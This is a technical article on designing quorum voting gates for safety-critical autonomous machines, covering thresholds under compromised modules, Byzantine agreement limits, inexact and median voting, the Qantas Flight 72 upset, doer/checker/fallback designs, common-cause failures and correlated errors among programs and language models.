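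Sah's formula assumes that every module is sound. A designer who expects one of three modules to be compromised and approve every command can apply the formula to the other two, of which M − 1 must approve. With *w* = 10, the formula gives 1.25, which rounds up to 2, so both must approve and the best threshold for the whole gate rises from 2-of-3 to 3-of-3. But if the compromised module refused every command instead, a 3-of-3 gate would never release one.

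### How many modules a gate needs

Some limits hold however accurate the modules are. Let *f* be the number of compromised modules that the gate has to tolerate.

- **Safety:** M must be at least *f* + 1. With a lower threshold, the compromised modules could approve a dangerous command by themselves.
- **Continued working:** N must be at least M + *f*. The compromised modules may all refuse or fall silent, so the sound ones must be able to reach the threshold alone.

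Together these limits require N to be at least 2*f* + 1, so a gate needs three modules to tolerate one compromised module and five to tolerate two. If it has exactly 2*f* + 1 modules, the only suitable threshold is *f* + 1.

Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* gives the same number for replicas. With 2*f* + 1 replicas, a majority of the outputs are still correct after *f* replicas fail in arbitrary ways. If a failed replica always stops and the others can detect this, *f* + 1 replicas are enough, because every output produced is correct.

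A system needs still more relays if some may be restarting for maintenance. The substation design by Bommareddy and colleagues uses 2*f* + *k* + 1 relays, where *k* is the number that may be restarting at once. With *f* and *k* both equal to 1, that makes four. Conventional Byzantine replication, which also puts all commands in an agreed order, would need 3*f* + 2*k* + 1, or six. Each relay costs tens of thousands of dollars, so needing two more could deter a utility from installing the system.

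The *f* + 1 limit guarantees that at least one sound module has approved, but a sound module can be wrong. In a 3-of-5 gate with two hostile approvers, a mistake by any one of the three sound modules is enough for a dangerous command to be accepted. The dangerous-acceptance rate is therefore 1 − 0.99³, or 0.0297, which is higher than for a 2-of-3 gate with one hostile approver. A designer who wants at least *s* sound approvals for every command needs M to be at least *f* + *s* and N to be at least 2*f* + *s*. The smallest gate that provides two sound approvals despite one compromised module is 3-of-4.

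Chepuri and Srivastava make a similar distinction for their robot authorisation gate, which can require a threshold of approvals. They prove that an attacker without the required signing keys has only a negligible chance of meeting the threshold. The proof does not cover perception errors or software bugs, which they say builders must measure separately.

The yard truck's checkers test different things. When a worker stands on an authorised path, the route-and-authority checker approves the unsafe command, as a hostile approver would, and a plain 2-of-3 count is certain to pass it. Requiring approval from both checkers reduces that chance to 0.01, the collision checker's own chance of approving it. If the collision checker were compromised, the gate would not protect the worker at all.

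Each kind of danger therefore needs its own *f* + 1 approvals from modules that can detect it. The truck could have three collision checkers and three route-and-authority checkers, with at least two approvals required from each group. If errors were independent, a command to drive at a worker would then pass with probability 0.000298. A safe command would be rejected with probability 0.0006, compared with 0.0199 if each group had only one checker. This design would need six checkers instead of two, and it would be hard to make their errors independent.

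### When the number rises to 3f + 1

The 2*f* + 1 limit assumes that one voter counts the votes, or that several voters all receive the same votes. Suppose instead that the truck's steering and brakes each had their own voter, and a compromised module sent them opposite votes. If its vote decided both counts, the steering could follow the new path while the brakes began a controlled stop. With M at least *f* + 1, the steering would still have at least one sound approval, but the truck would carry out parts of two different plans.

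In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that reaching agreement despite *f* modules that send false or conflicting messages can require 3*f* + 1 participants. In their example, a commanding general and two lieutenants communicate by unsigned messages. Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack", but Lieutenant 2 reports having received "retreat". Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether the commander or Lieutenant 2 is the traitor. Lieutenant 1 must attack if the commander is loyal, and therefore also attacks if the commander is the traitor, because the messages look the same. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who receives "retreat" must retreat. A traitorous commander who sends the two loyal lieutenants different orders can therefore make them do opposite things.

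Four generals can tolerate one traitor, because the three lieutenants can compare what they received and take the majority. For *f* traitors, 3*f* generals are too few. If 3*f* were enough, three generals could each simulate *f* of them and tolerate one traitor, which is impossible. Signatures remove this limit because a traitor can no longer misreport what the commander said.

Roth and Haeberlen argue in *Do Not Overpay for Fault Tolerance!* that designers of real-time systems often use 3*f* + 1 replicas when they need fewer. If message delays have a known limit and the network is reliable, conflicting messages are a serious problem only when the modules communicate over separate links and do not sign their messages. On a shared bus, every receiver gets the same message, so a module cannot send different votes to different receivers. With signatures, receivers can forward the votes they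 get and detect any module that signed two conflicting votes.

Unlimited delays can also raise the number of modules needed to 3*f* + 1, even when messages are signed. A voter cannot distinguish a slow module from one that will never reply, so it has to decide after receiving messages from N − *f* modules. Another voter may decide using a different group of N − *f*, but the two groups have at least N − 2*f* modules in common. Up to *f* of these shared modules may be compromised. For the groups to share at least one uncompromised module, N − 2*f* must be at least *f* + 1, so N must be at least 3*f* + 1.

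Roth and Haeberlen consider unlimited delays rare in systems with hard deadlines. The truck's gate avoids the problem because its single voter counts a late vote as no approval.

If a network can lose messages, no fixed time limit guarantees delivery, so a designer who requires absolute certainty must treat delays as unlimited. This is unnecessary if the designer accepts a very small chance of failure. For example, if a network loses one message in a thousand, independently, the chance of losing all three copies of a message is one in a billion.

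To show how much designers can save, Roth and Haeberlen re-examined a 2020 protocol by Gujarati, Bozhko and Brandenburg for keeping replicas consistent over Ethernet. The protocol used a Byzantine method, although the faults it had to handle were random. With eight replicas and four rounds of messages, each replica stored 1,100 values. A simpler replacement stored eight and failed less often in their model. The replacement catches errors by repeating a calculation, which works because random corruption rarely produces the same wrong answer every time. A compromised module can do so, which makes the replacement unsuitable for a gate that has to withstand attack.

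A bus or signatures can help voters agree on how each module voted, even when most modules are compromised. But those votes may be wrong, so a gate still needs 2*f* + 1 modules.

### Votes to act and votes to stop

Engineers who design shutdown systems for industrial plants use the same notation to count votes to stop. In a 1oo2 ("one out of two") system, either of two sensors can shut the plant down. A quorum gate counts votes to act, so either module in a 1-of-2 gate can start a movement. A designer who copied 1oo2 from a plant as a cautious choice would get a dangerous-acceptance rate of 0.0199, compared with 0.0001 for a 2-of-2 gate.

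The conversion is simple. An M-of-N gate stops the machine when fewer than M modules approve, which means that at least N − M + 1 withhold approval. M-of-N to act is therefore the same as (N − M + 1)-of-N to stop:

| Votes to act | Votes to stop |
|---|---|
| 1-of-2 | 2-of-2 |
| 2-of-2 | 1-of-2 |
| 2-of-3 | 2-of-3 |
| 3-of-3 | 1-of-3 |
| 3-of-4 | 2-of-4 |
| 3-of-5 | 3-of-5 |

When the threshold is a bare majority of an odd number, approving an action takes as many votes as blocking it, so confusion about what 2-of-3 counts does little harm. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* describes 2oo3 as needing two of three units for the system to operate, while Ye uses it for two of three sensors detecting a danger, but both descriptions fit the same voting circuit.

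Even specialists make mistakes with other thresholds. Ye uses the conversion to calculate false shutdowns. If any two of five sensors can shut a plant down, at least four must avoid a false alarm to keep it running. Ye says a technical report from ISA, a professional society for automation engineers, gives the wrong formula for 2oo4 because it leaves out the conversion to 3oo4.

The conversion also depends on how the voter counts a missing vote. In the truck's gate, a silent module counts as a refusal. In a shutdown system, a dead sensor may or may not count as a vote to shut down, and Ye notes that designers sometimes make detected failures trigger the shutdown. If they do not, then once a 2-of-3 system loses one sensor, both remaining sensors must report a danger before the plant stops. When a 2-of-3 gate loses a module, by contrast, either remaining module can stop the machine. Because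 "2-of-3" alone does not distinguish these cases, a specification should also state what each vote means and how the voter counts a missing one.

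## Comparing outputs when correct modules can differ

Counting approvals is simple when every module outputs yes or no. When replicas instead each compute a steering angle or a path, the voter needs a rule for deciding which of these numerical outputs agree.

### Exact agreement

Under *exact voting*, two outputs agree only if they are identical. This works when replicas run the same software on the same agreed inputs, as the Space Shuttle's computers did. Any difference then means something has broken, and the voter can detect even a single wrong bit. The method fails if the inputs differ at all, because a camera image taken a few milliseconds later can change the last digit of a steering angle. Adding the same numbers in a different order can also change that digit.

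*Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) points out that two identical neural networks should give identical outputs for the same input, so an exact vote only confirms that the hardware ran the network correctly. The study therefore tested pairs of networks that stored their numbers with different precision. Such pairs are less likely to share a mistake, but when they disagree they produce a third result, "undecided", which a gate would have to treat as a refusal.

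### Agreement within a tolerance

Most voters for sensor readings and control commands use *inexact voting*, which treats two outputs as agreeing if they differ by no more than a set tolerance.

Widening the tolerance reduces false refusals but lets a compromised module introduce a larger error without being detected. Suppose two correct replicas compute the yard truck's steering angle, and their differences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5°. With a tolerance of 1.5°, they disagree in 0.27% of decisions. At ten decisions a second, that is once every 37 seconds if successive decisions are independent. A tolerance of 2.5° reduces this to once every two days, but a compromised module's steering angle can then be 2.5° off and still count as agreeing. If the gate forwarded that angle, a truck with a 3 m wheelbase would be 0.7 m off its path after two seconds.

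Agreement within a tolerance can also be ambiguous. If three replicas propose 4°, 6° and 8° and the tolerance is 2.5°, the first agrees with the second and the second with the third, but the first and third disagree. The specification has to define whether this counts as a majority and, if so, which value the gate passes on.

Many designs also ignore a disagreement until it has lasted for a set time, as the Shuttle's actuators did. This keeps a brief glitch from disabling a healthy module, but it also lets a module send wrong values for short periods without losing its vote.

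### Middle-value selection

A voter can avoid tolerances by passing on the median, or middle value. If three modules propose 4.0°, 4.6° and 30°, the median is 4.6°, while the average is 12.9°. With *f* bad modules out of 2*f* + 1, such as one out of three, the median always lies within the range of the sound values, because moving it outside that range would take *f* + 1 bad modules. An attacker can therefore shift the output by no more than the sound modules already differ.

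However, three numbers have a middle value even when they are far apart, so the gate needs a separate check for disagreement. It also needs a rule for when one value is missing, because two numbers have no middle value.

### How one unit's bad data pitched an airliner down

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas Flight 72 suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet. Only one of its three air data units was faulty. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the accident to the logic that compared the units' data and describes how the bad values passed through it.

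Each unit supplied the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls. The flight control computers used the median of the three units' values for most measurements, but not for angle of attack. Sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. When the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both right-hand sensors could be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one on the left.

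The computers therefore used the average of values 1 and 2, and used the median only to detect bad values. Two timers controlled what happened next:

- If any value differed from the median by more than a threshold for over 1 second, the computers rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
- As soon as value 1 or 2 crossed the threshold, the computers ignored both and used their last good result for 1.2 seconds.

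When the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted the current average of values 1 and 2 once, without comparing it with the median. They also skipped their usual limit on how fast the result could change. The first dive happened like this:

1. Unit 1 began sending brief false values, or spikes, probably because it attached the label of one measurement to the data of another.
2. A spike in its angle of attack crossed the threshold, and the computers held their last good result, 2.3°.
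3. The spike ended within a second, so the computers did not reject the unit.
4. Another spike, of 50.6°, was present when the 1.2 seconds ended. The computers averaged it with the correct 2.3° from unit 2 and got about 26°.
5. Two automatic protections reacted to the false 26° and together moved the elevators 10° in the nose-down direction. For about two seconds, the captain's sidestick had no effect.

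The aircraft lost 690 feet in 23 seconds. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. A plain median would have excluded the spike because the other two units were giving normal values.

The spare computers did not protect the aircraft because they used the same algorithm. Less than three minutes after the first dive, more spikes from unit 1 caused the computer that had since taken control to pitch the aircraft down again.

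Airbus introduced the flaw while fixing an earlier problem. On a test flight in 1991, the original logic rejected a correct value from sensor 1, so Airbus added the 1.2-second hold. Its safety assessment considered spikes and concluded that no failure of a single unit could defeat the new algorithm. The ATSB found no other case in more than 28 million flight hours, so ordinary flight testing was very unlikely to reveal the problem. Airbus later removed the hold and added a check that rejects a unit whose values oscillate.

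The investigators recommended that designers consider different input values in every mode of operation, particularly during transitions between modes. This applies directly to quorum gates. A gate that holds an old command during a disagreement should compare the modules' outputs again before it accepts a new one.

### When the average of two safe paths is a crash

All of these methods assume that correct modules produce similar numbers, which is often untrue of planners. Suppose a pallet lies in the middle of the truck's lane. One planner's path passes 1.5 m to the left of it and another's passes 1.5 m to the right. Both paths are safe, but their average runs into the pallet.

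*A Distributed Model Predictive Control Framework for Road-Following Formation Control* (2016) describes the same problem for cars driving in formation. An obstacle in the middle of the road divides the possible paths into two classes, left and right. No path in one class can change gradually into a path in the other without crossing the obstacle, so there is no safe compromise between them.

Middle-value selection can also fail, because a command has several parts. Suppose the first planner's command is to steer 10° left at 2 m/s, the second's is to steer 10° right at the same speed, and the third's is to keep the wheels straight and stop. The median steering angle is straight ahead and the median speed is 2 m/s, so a gate that took the median of each part separately would drive the truck into the pallet, although no planner proposed that. Inexact voting would avoid the crash by stopping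 the truck because no two commands match, but it would do so even though all three planners were working correctly.

One solution is to decide which side of an obstacle to pass on before comparing paths. The formation framework assigns each obstacle to the nearer side of the road, which leaves only one way around it. Replicas that follow this rule can compare their paths within a tolerance. They still need to agree on where the obstacle is, since position estimates that differ by a few centimetres near the centre line could put it on opposite sides.

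A designer can also have the modules vote on a yes-or-no question instead of a path. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety methods behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away from the road. In a simplified example, a car has a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car brakes if at least two of the three sensors detect a pedestrian, even if they disagree on exactly where the pedestrian is. With estimated miss rates of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002 for the three sensors, and independent errors, the vote misses about one pedestrian in 91,000.

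### One module proposes and another judges

Doer/checker designs apply the same idea to whole paths. The truck's collision checker only tests whether the planner's path is clear. It does not plan a path of its own, so it can approve a clear path on either side of the pallet.

The *doer/checker/fallback* design adds a module that supplies a safe alternative when the checker rejects a command. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version in which a monitor evaluates the main channel's intermediate results and final commands. A selector then approves the commands, rejects them or switches to a channel that brings the vehicle to a low-risk state.

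The checker's mistakes are harder to count than a replica's. If the checker brakes and no accident follows, that does not show that braking was necessary, because braking changed what happened next.

A fallback may be unsuitable, so some designs have several. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes a vehicle that first tries to continue along its last planned path, then switches to a separate fail-safe path, and finally makes an emergency stop. Only the emergency stop skips verification, because no option would remain if a verifier rejected it. It must therefore be simple and predictable, and work without any understanding of the surroundings. In a driving simulator with hand-made scenarios, the vehicle avoided collisions even when a planning component gave unsafe commands.

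A system with only one fallback planner usually stops when a command is refused. In simulations for *The Safety Shell* (2023), a basic design of this kind switched to its fallback and stopped whenever its safety channel predicted a collision. Designs with two or three parallel channels could use another channel's path instead. They kept going without emergency braking in six of seven tests. In the remaining test, they did so at speeds below 10 m/s.

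### Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback rule

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems, has proposed a similar design as a general replacement for majority voting. Its chief executive and its chief technology officer, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, illustrate the rule with three systems that have to work out where the car's lane is:

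- The **Primary** predicts the position of the lane.
- The **Guardian** judges whether the Primary's prediction is valid.
- The **Fallback** makes its own prediction.

If the Guardian accepts the Primary's prediction, the car uses it. Otherwise it uses the Fallback's.

For a yes-or-no decision, this is the same as 2-of-3 voting. In Mobileye's example, a camera (Primary), a radar (Guardian) and a lidar (Fallback) decide whether to brake. If the camera and radar agree, the car follows them. If they disagree, it follows the lidar, which must agree with one of them.

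Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz also state how often the combination fails. If each system fails with probability at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combined probability is of order ε². When all three rates equal ε, the exact figure is easy to derive, because there are only three ways to end up with a wrong result:

- The Primary is wrong and the Guardian accepts it: ε × ε.
- The Primary is wrong, the Guardian rejects it, and the Fallback is wrong too: ε × (1 − ε) × ε.
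- The Primary is right, the Guardian rejects it anyway, and the Fallback is wrong: (1 − ε) × ε × ε.

The total is:

failure probability = ε² + 2ε²(1 − ε) = 3ε² − 2ε³

This is the same as the 2-of-3 formula, so the rule extends majority voting to decisions such as paths without losing accuracy, as long as the failures are independent.

It is also just as vulnerable to a compromised member. A compromised Primary always proposes a wrong path. The car follows that path if the Guardian makes a mistake, and follows another wrong path if the Guardian rejects the first but the Fallback errs:

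failure probability with one compromised member = ε + (1 − ε)ε = 2ε − ε²

A compromised Fallback also raises the probability to about 2ε, because it can do harm whenever the Primary or the Guardian errs. A compromised Guardian has the same effect if it sees both proposals and picks the wrong one whenever it can. The probability is also about 2ε for a 2-of-3 gate with one hostile approver.

Even 2ε may be too optimistic when the attacker controls the Primary. The Guardian's error rate comes from ordinary mistakes, but an attacker can search for a path that the Guardian is especially likely to misjudge.

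A slow vehicle can use a controlled stop as its Fallback instead of a second planner, as the yard truck does. If that stop is always safe, harm occurs only if both the Primary and the Guardian are wrong, which has probability ε², as in a 2-of-2 gate. But every false alarm by the Guardian stops the truck. A second planner avoids most of these stops, which matters more on a motorway than in a yard.

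### Four designs for a highway pilot

Voting and checking are difficult to compare because published designs make different assumptions. Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, modelled four designs with common assumptions. The application was a highway pilot, a system that drives on highways without human supervision. The designs were:

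- **Triple redundancy.** Three complete driving channels run different software, and a voter looks for a majority within a tolerance.
- **Channel-wise doer/checker/fallback.** One monitor checks both the main driving system and the fallback system. A failure in any of the three leads to a stop.
- **Layer-wise doer/checker/fallback.** The main and fallback systems each have their own checker. The vehicle can keep driving after the fallback layer fails.
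- **AD-EYE.** A monitor sets limits within which the main channel may drive. If the main channel breaks them, a separate channel stops the vehicle using paths validated in advance. The monitor does not check this second channel's output.

Each design has two identical voters or selectors, so that one can fail without stopping the vehicle. If they cannot choose a command, the vehicle carries out an emergency stop stored in advance.

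The model is a stochastic activity network, a diagram of states with random transitions between them. Parts fail at constant rates and nobody repairs them. The vehicle keeps working until it reaches either a safe state, meaning a controlled stop, or an unsafe one. The main assumptions were:

| Assumption | Baseline value |
|---|---|
| Failures of a complex part, such as a planner or checker | 10⁻⁵ per hour |
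| Failures of a simple part, such as a voter | 10⁻⁶ per hour |
| Share of complex-part failures that affect one part alone | 87.5% |
| Share of failed complex parts that become erratic rather than silent | 30% |
| Chance that the stored emergency stop succeeds | 85% |
| Disagreement between sound channels, triple redundancy only | 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ per hour |

Drago and colleagues then calculated how likely each design was to avoid the unsafe state and to still be driving, at intervals up to 35,000 hours. They also calculated how likely each design was to end in a safe stop if it ran until it failed. The table ranks the results.

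| Design | Avoiding the unsafe state | Still driving | Ending in a safe stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise doer/checker/fallback | 1st | 3rd | Low |
| Channel-wise doer/checker/fallback | 2nd | 5th | 2nd |
| Triple redundancy, rare disagreement | 3rd | Joint 1st | Low |
| AD-EYE | 4th | 4th | 1st |
| Triple redundancy, medium disagreement | 5th | Joint 1st | Low |
| Triple redundancy, frequent disagreement | 6th | 6th | 3rd |

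The channel-wise design did not overtake triple redundancy with rare disagreement until later in the period. The designs ranked in much the same order by mean time to failure as in the "still driving" column.

Designs that keep a vehicle driving after a fault did well at first but badly when run until they failed, because they accumulate faults along the way. Layer-wise checking was the safest design up to 35,000 hours, but when run to failure, its chance of ending safely was about the same as that of triple redundancy with rare disagreement. The long-run result matters less for a real fleet, because an operator would normally repair a vehicle soon after the first fault appeared.

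Disagreement between correctly working channels made the largest difference. When it occurred at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, triple redundancy was the worst design on both safety and reliability. Each disagreement triggers an emergency stop, which fails 15% of the time, so disagreements alone lead to an unsafe state at a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. On the same assumptions, a single channel with no voter would become unsafe at about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

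Even the highest disagreement rate in the model is low for planners that choose their own paths. The truck's two steering replicas, with a tolerance of 2.5°, would disagree at about 200 times that rate.

Drago and colleagues varied the share of failures that affect one part alone from about 80% to 95%. The rest were common-cause failures, in which one event disables several parts at once. Changing the share left the ranking of the designs by mean time to failure unchanged and hardly affected how often each ended safely. A larger share of common-cause failures lengthened the mean time to failure, because each part's total failure rate stayed fixed and there were therefore fewer failure events overall. The model covers parts that break down at random times, but not planners that all misread the same sign.

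Two other assumptions had clearer effects:

- **Erratic failures.** Raising their share from 10% to 50% made unsafe endings more likely for layer-wise checking and, to a lesser extent, triple redundancy. It had little effect on the two designs that try to stop at the first failure. Their mean time to failure even rose, because some silent failures stop the vehicle at once while an erratic failure can lead to a slower, controlled stop.
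- **The emergency stop.** Changing its success rate between 75% and 95% mattered most for AD-EYE and the channel-wise design, which rely on it most. It had no effect on mean time to failure.

Stopping from 5 m/s in a yard should succeed more often than stopping in highway traffic, so these two designs probably suit the truck better than the table suggests.

Two of the five authors work for TTTech Auto, a Vienna company that supplies safety software for vehicles. One of them also helped write the 2023 industry white paper that selected the four designs, and the working group behind that white paper helped choose the model's parameters. The paper does not promote any one design as the best, but it has no data from real vehicles to test the parameters against. Its rankings are much more useful for understanding the tradeoffs than for predicting how often a particular vehicle would fail.

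### Following the last working channel

If one channel is silent and the other two disagree, the triple-redundancy voter rejects both outputs and starts the emergency stop. If two channels are silent, it uses the third channel's output, although it has nothing to compare that output with.

The purpose is to keep the vehicle driving. The stored emergency stop fails 15% of the time in the model, while a lone channel becomes erratic at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. On a highway, driving to the next exit is therefore much safer than stopping immediately.

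The argument fails if the vehicle keeps going indefinitely, as it does in the model. The last channel eventually breaks down. When it does, there is a 30% chance that it becomes erratic, which is unsafe because no other channel can outvote it, and a 70% chance that it falls silent, in which case the emergency stop fails 15% of the time. The total risk is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.15, or about 40%, compared with 15% for stopping as soon as the second channel fell silent. A designer who lets a vehicle continue on one channel should therefore limit how far it can go.

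The rule is much more dangerous when the system is under attack. A compromised channel cannot outvote two healthy ones, but it may be able to silence them, for example by flooding a shared network. The voter would then follow the compromised channel, reducing the 2-of-3 threshold to 1-of-1. The yard truck's gate avoids this by treating silence as a refusal, so an attacker who silences the checkers can stop the truck but not drive it.

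## Making the approvals independent

The error rates calculated for each threshold leave out common-cause failures. To reduce such failures, the designer has to find out what the modules share and decide what is worth separating.

### What modules can share

In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen divide a shared cause into a *root cause*, which is the basic fault or event, and a *coupling factor*, which exposes several units to it, such as the same hardware, location or maintenance staff. Suppose a technician follows a faulty procedure and miscalibrates two of the yard truck's sensors. The faulty procedure is the root cause, and using it on both sensors is the coupling factor. Correcting the procedure removes the root cause, and calibrating the sensors by different methods removes the coupling factor.

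The table lists what the truck's modules could share. The costs and benefits are engineering judgements, not measurements.

| Shared item | How it can mislead several modules | Cost of separating it | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A dirty camera hides a worker from both the planner and the collision checker | A second sensor, ideally of another type, with its own calibration | One bad sensor no longer misleads both modules |
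| Map | An old map shows a closed lane as open | A second map to survey and update, and false refusals when the maps differ | Catches mistakes in one map, but not changes missing from both |
| Power supply | A voltage dip corrupts or silences every module | Extra supplies and wiring | Mostly fewer needless stops, since a silent module counts as a refusal |
| Clock | A stopped clock makes old data look fresh | Separate clocks and a check that they agree | Catches out-of-date data and approvals |
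| Code | One bug gives the same wrong result everywhere | A second team and about twice the development work | Fewer shared bugs, but still some |
| Training data | No module has learned to recognise a person carrying a large panel | A second set of images to collect and label | Fewer shared blind spots, except for things that are rare in both sets |
| Model family | Related models misread the same scene | A second supplier, more testing and possibly a less accurate model | Usually a modest drop in shared errors |
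| Prompt | Vague wording leads every model to overlook the same hazard | Little to write, but each prompt needs its own tests | Catches bad wording, but not misconceptions that the models share |
| The proposer's account of the scene | The planner reports an empty lane and the checker relies on the report | Separate sensor data for the checker, and time to process it | The checker can catch what the planner missed |

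The last row can make a checker useless. If the truck's collision checker used only the planner's description, it would miss any worker the description left out. The truck avoids this because its collision checker has its own sensors.

Different types of sensor can share a weakness. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) classifies faults in cameras, lidars and radars by their origin. Fog and snow scatter light, which degrades both cameras and lidars, while bad weather affects radar much less. But temperature changes can disturb the calibration of both lidar and radar. A designer therefore has to choose sensor pairs for particular hazards.

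Separation matters most between modules that guard against the same danger. If the planner and the collision checker both fail to detect a worker, the route-and-authority checker will not stop the truck. The collision checker and the route-and-authority checker can share more with each other, since neither could compensate for the other's mistake.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers often estimate the effect of shared causes with the *beta-factor model*, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It assumes that a fraction β of each module's failures hit all the modules at once, and that the rest are independent. If a sound module approves a dangerous command with probability *p*, then for two modules that must both approve:

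dangerous acceptance for 2-of-2 = β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]²

With *p* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shared term is 0.001 and the independent term is 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, compared with 0.0001 for fully independent modules. The next table extends the calculation to other thresholds.

| Threshold | β = 0 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 0.0001 | 0.000198 | 0.00108 | 0.00206 |
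| 2-of-3 | 0.000298 | 0.000392 | 0.00124 | 0.00219 |
| 3-of-4 | 0.00000397 | 0.000104 | 0.00100 | 0.00200 |

Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-4 makes dangerous acceptances 75 times rarer if the modules' errors are independent, but reduces them by only a fifth if β = 0.1. No threshold can bring the rate below β*p*, so after the first few modules, a designer gains more by reducing what the modules share or making each one more accurate than by adding more.

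False refusals are less sensitive to shared mistakes. Under 2-of-2, either module alone can block a safe command, so shared mistakes slightly lower the false refusal rate. With β = 0.1 and a 1% false refusal rate for each module, the combined rate falls from 0.0199 to 0.0189.

The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always affects every module. Fog might blind a camera and a lidar but leave a radar working. If each sensor fed a separate module, the fog could defeat a 2-of-3 gate but not a 3-of-3 gate, and the model cannot represent that difference.

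Choosing β is also difficult. The functional safety standard IEC 61508 has a checklist of 37 questions, which gives values between 0.5% and 5% for logic units and between 1% and 10% for sensors and actuators. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and that the standard does not explain the scores. A designer can also make one or two of the recommended improvements without changing β.

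Field data suggest that engineers tend to set β too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They proposed β values of 11% to 20% for equipment groups such as valves and gas detectors, where an industry handbook had used 5% to 7%. The results varied greatly between installations, and data on oil-plant valves are a poor guide to neural networks in trucks. But if experienced engineers underestimated β by half for familiar equipment, a designer should be wary of assuming a low value for a new kind of module.

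### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Having different people write each program seems a good defence against shared bugs. On Qantas Flight 72, the spare computers ran the same flawed algorithm, so a program written by a second team would have helped, provided that team had not made the same mistake.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each also had to pass 200 acceptance tests, which differed between programs so that they would not remove the same faults from every program.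 Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at their measured rates, they would have done so on about 127. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

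Some of the shared mistakes were conceptual. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer works with limited precision. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on every input where the second did. The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities, so they did not come from one group of classmates. A likely explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

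The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of separately written software, and several of his former students argued that the experiment had used casual methods, too little testing and too small a problem. They claimed that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA group had not tested its own programs for independence. They added that a NASA-led team had since reached the same conclusion with 20 programs from four universities. They also argued that UCLA's later specification contained so much design detail that programmers had little room to differ.

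Knight and Leveson had the stronger case in this argument, because their critics had no data showing independence. But their conclusion covered only one small problem and did not reject the use of several versions.

One objection is stronger for a quorum gate. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, pointed out that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the programs make similar mistakes at the same time. If they give different wrong answers, the voter detects a disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that giving no answer is also a failure. That is true for an aircraft that needs continuous control, but a truck can stop safely when its replicas disagree about a steering angle. Joseph's point does not apply to yes-or-no votes, because two wrong approvals are always identical.

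Using several versions still improved reliability. In a million tests, an average program failed about 700 times, while an average group of three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed about once. Separate programs can therefore be worth their cost, but multiplying their failure rates can overstate the benefit.

Ordinary testing also cannot establish independence when the required failure rate is extremely low, as Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. The usual target for critical airliner systems is at most one failure in a billion hours, which is far longer than anyone could run a test.

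### Shared errors among learned models

Language models have made it much cheaper to write extra versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes renewed experiments with generating many programs from one specification. But programs written by one model may all be based on the same misreading of the specification, and models from different companies also make many of the same errors.

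Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so choosing modules for accuracy can make them less independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered legal questions wrongly gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

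Correlation sharply reduces the value of extra votes. For *k* voters whose errors have an average correlation φ, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes with the same information:

effective votes = *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)φ]

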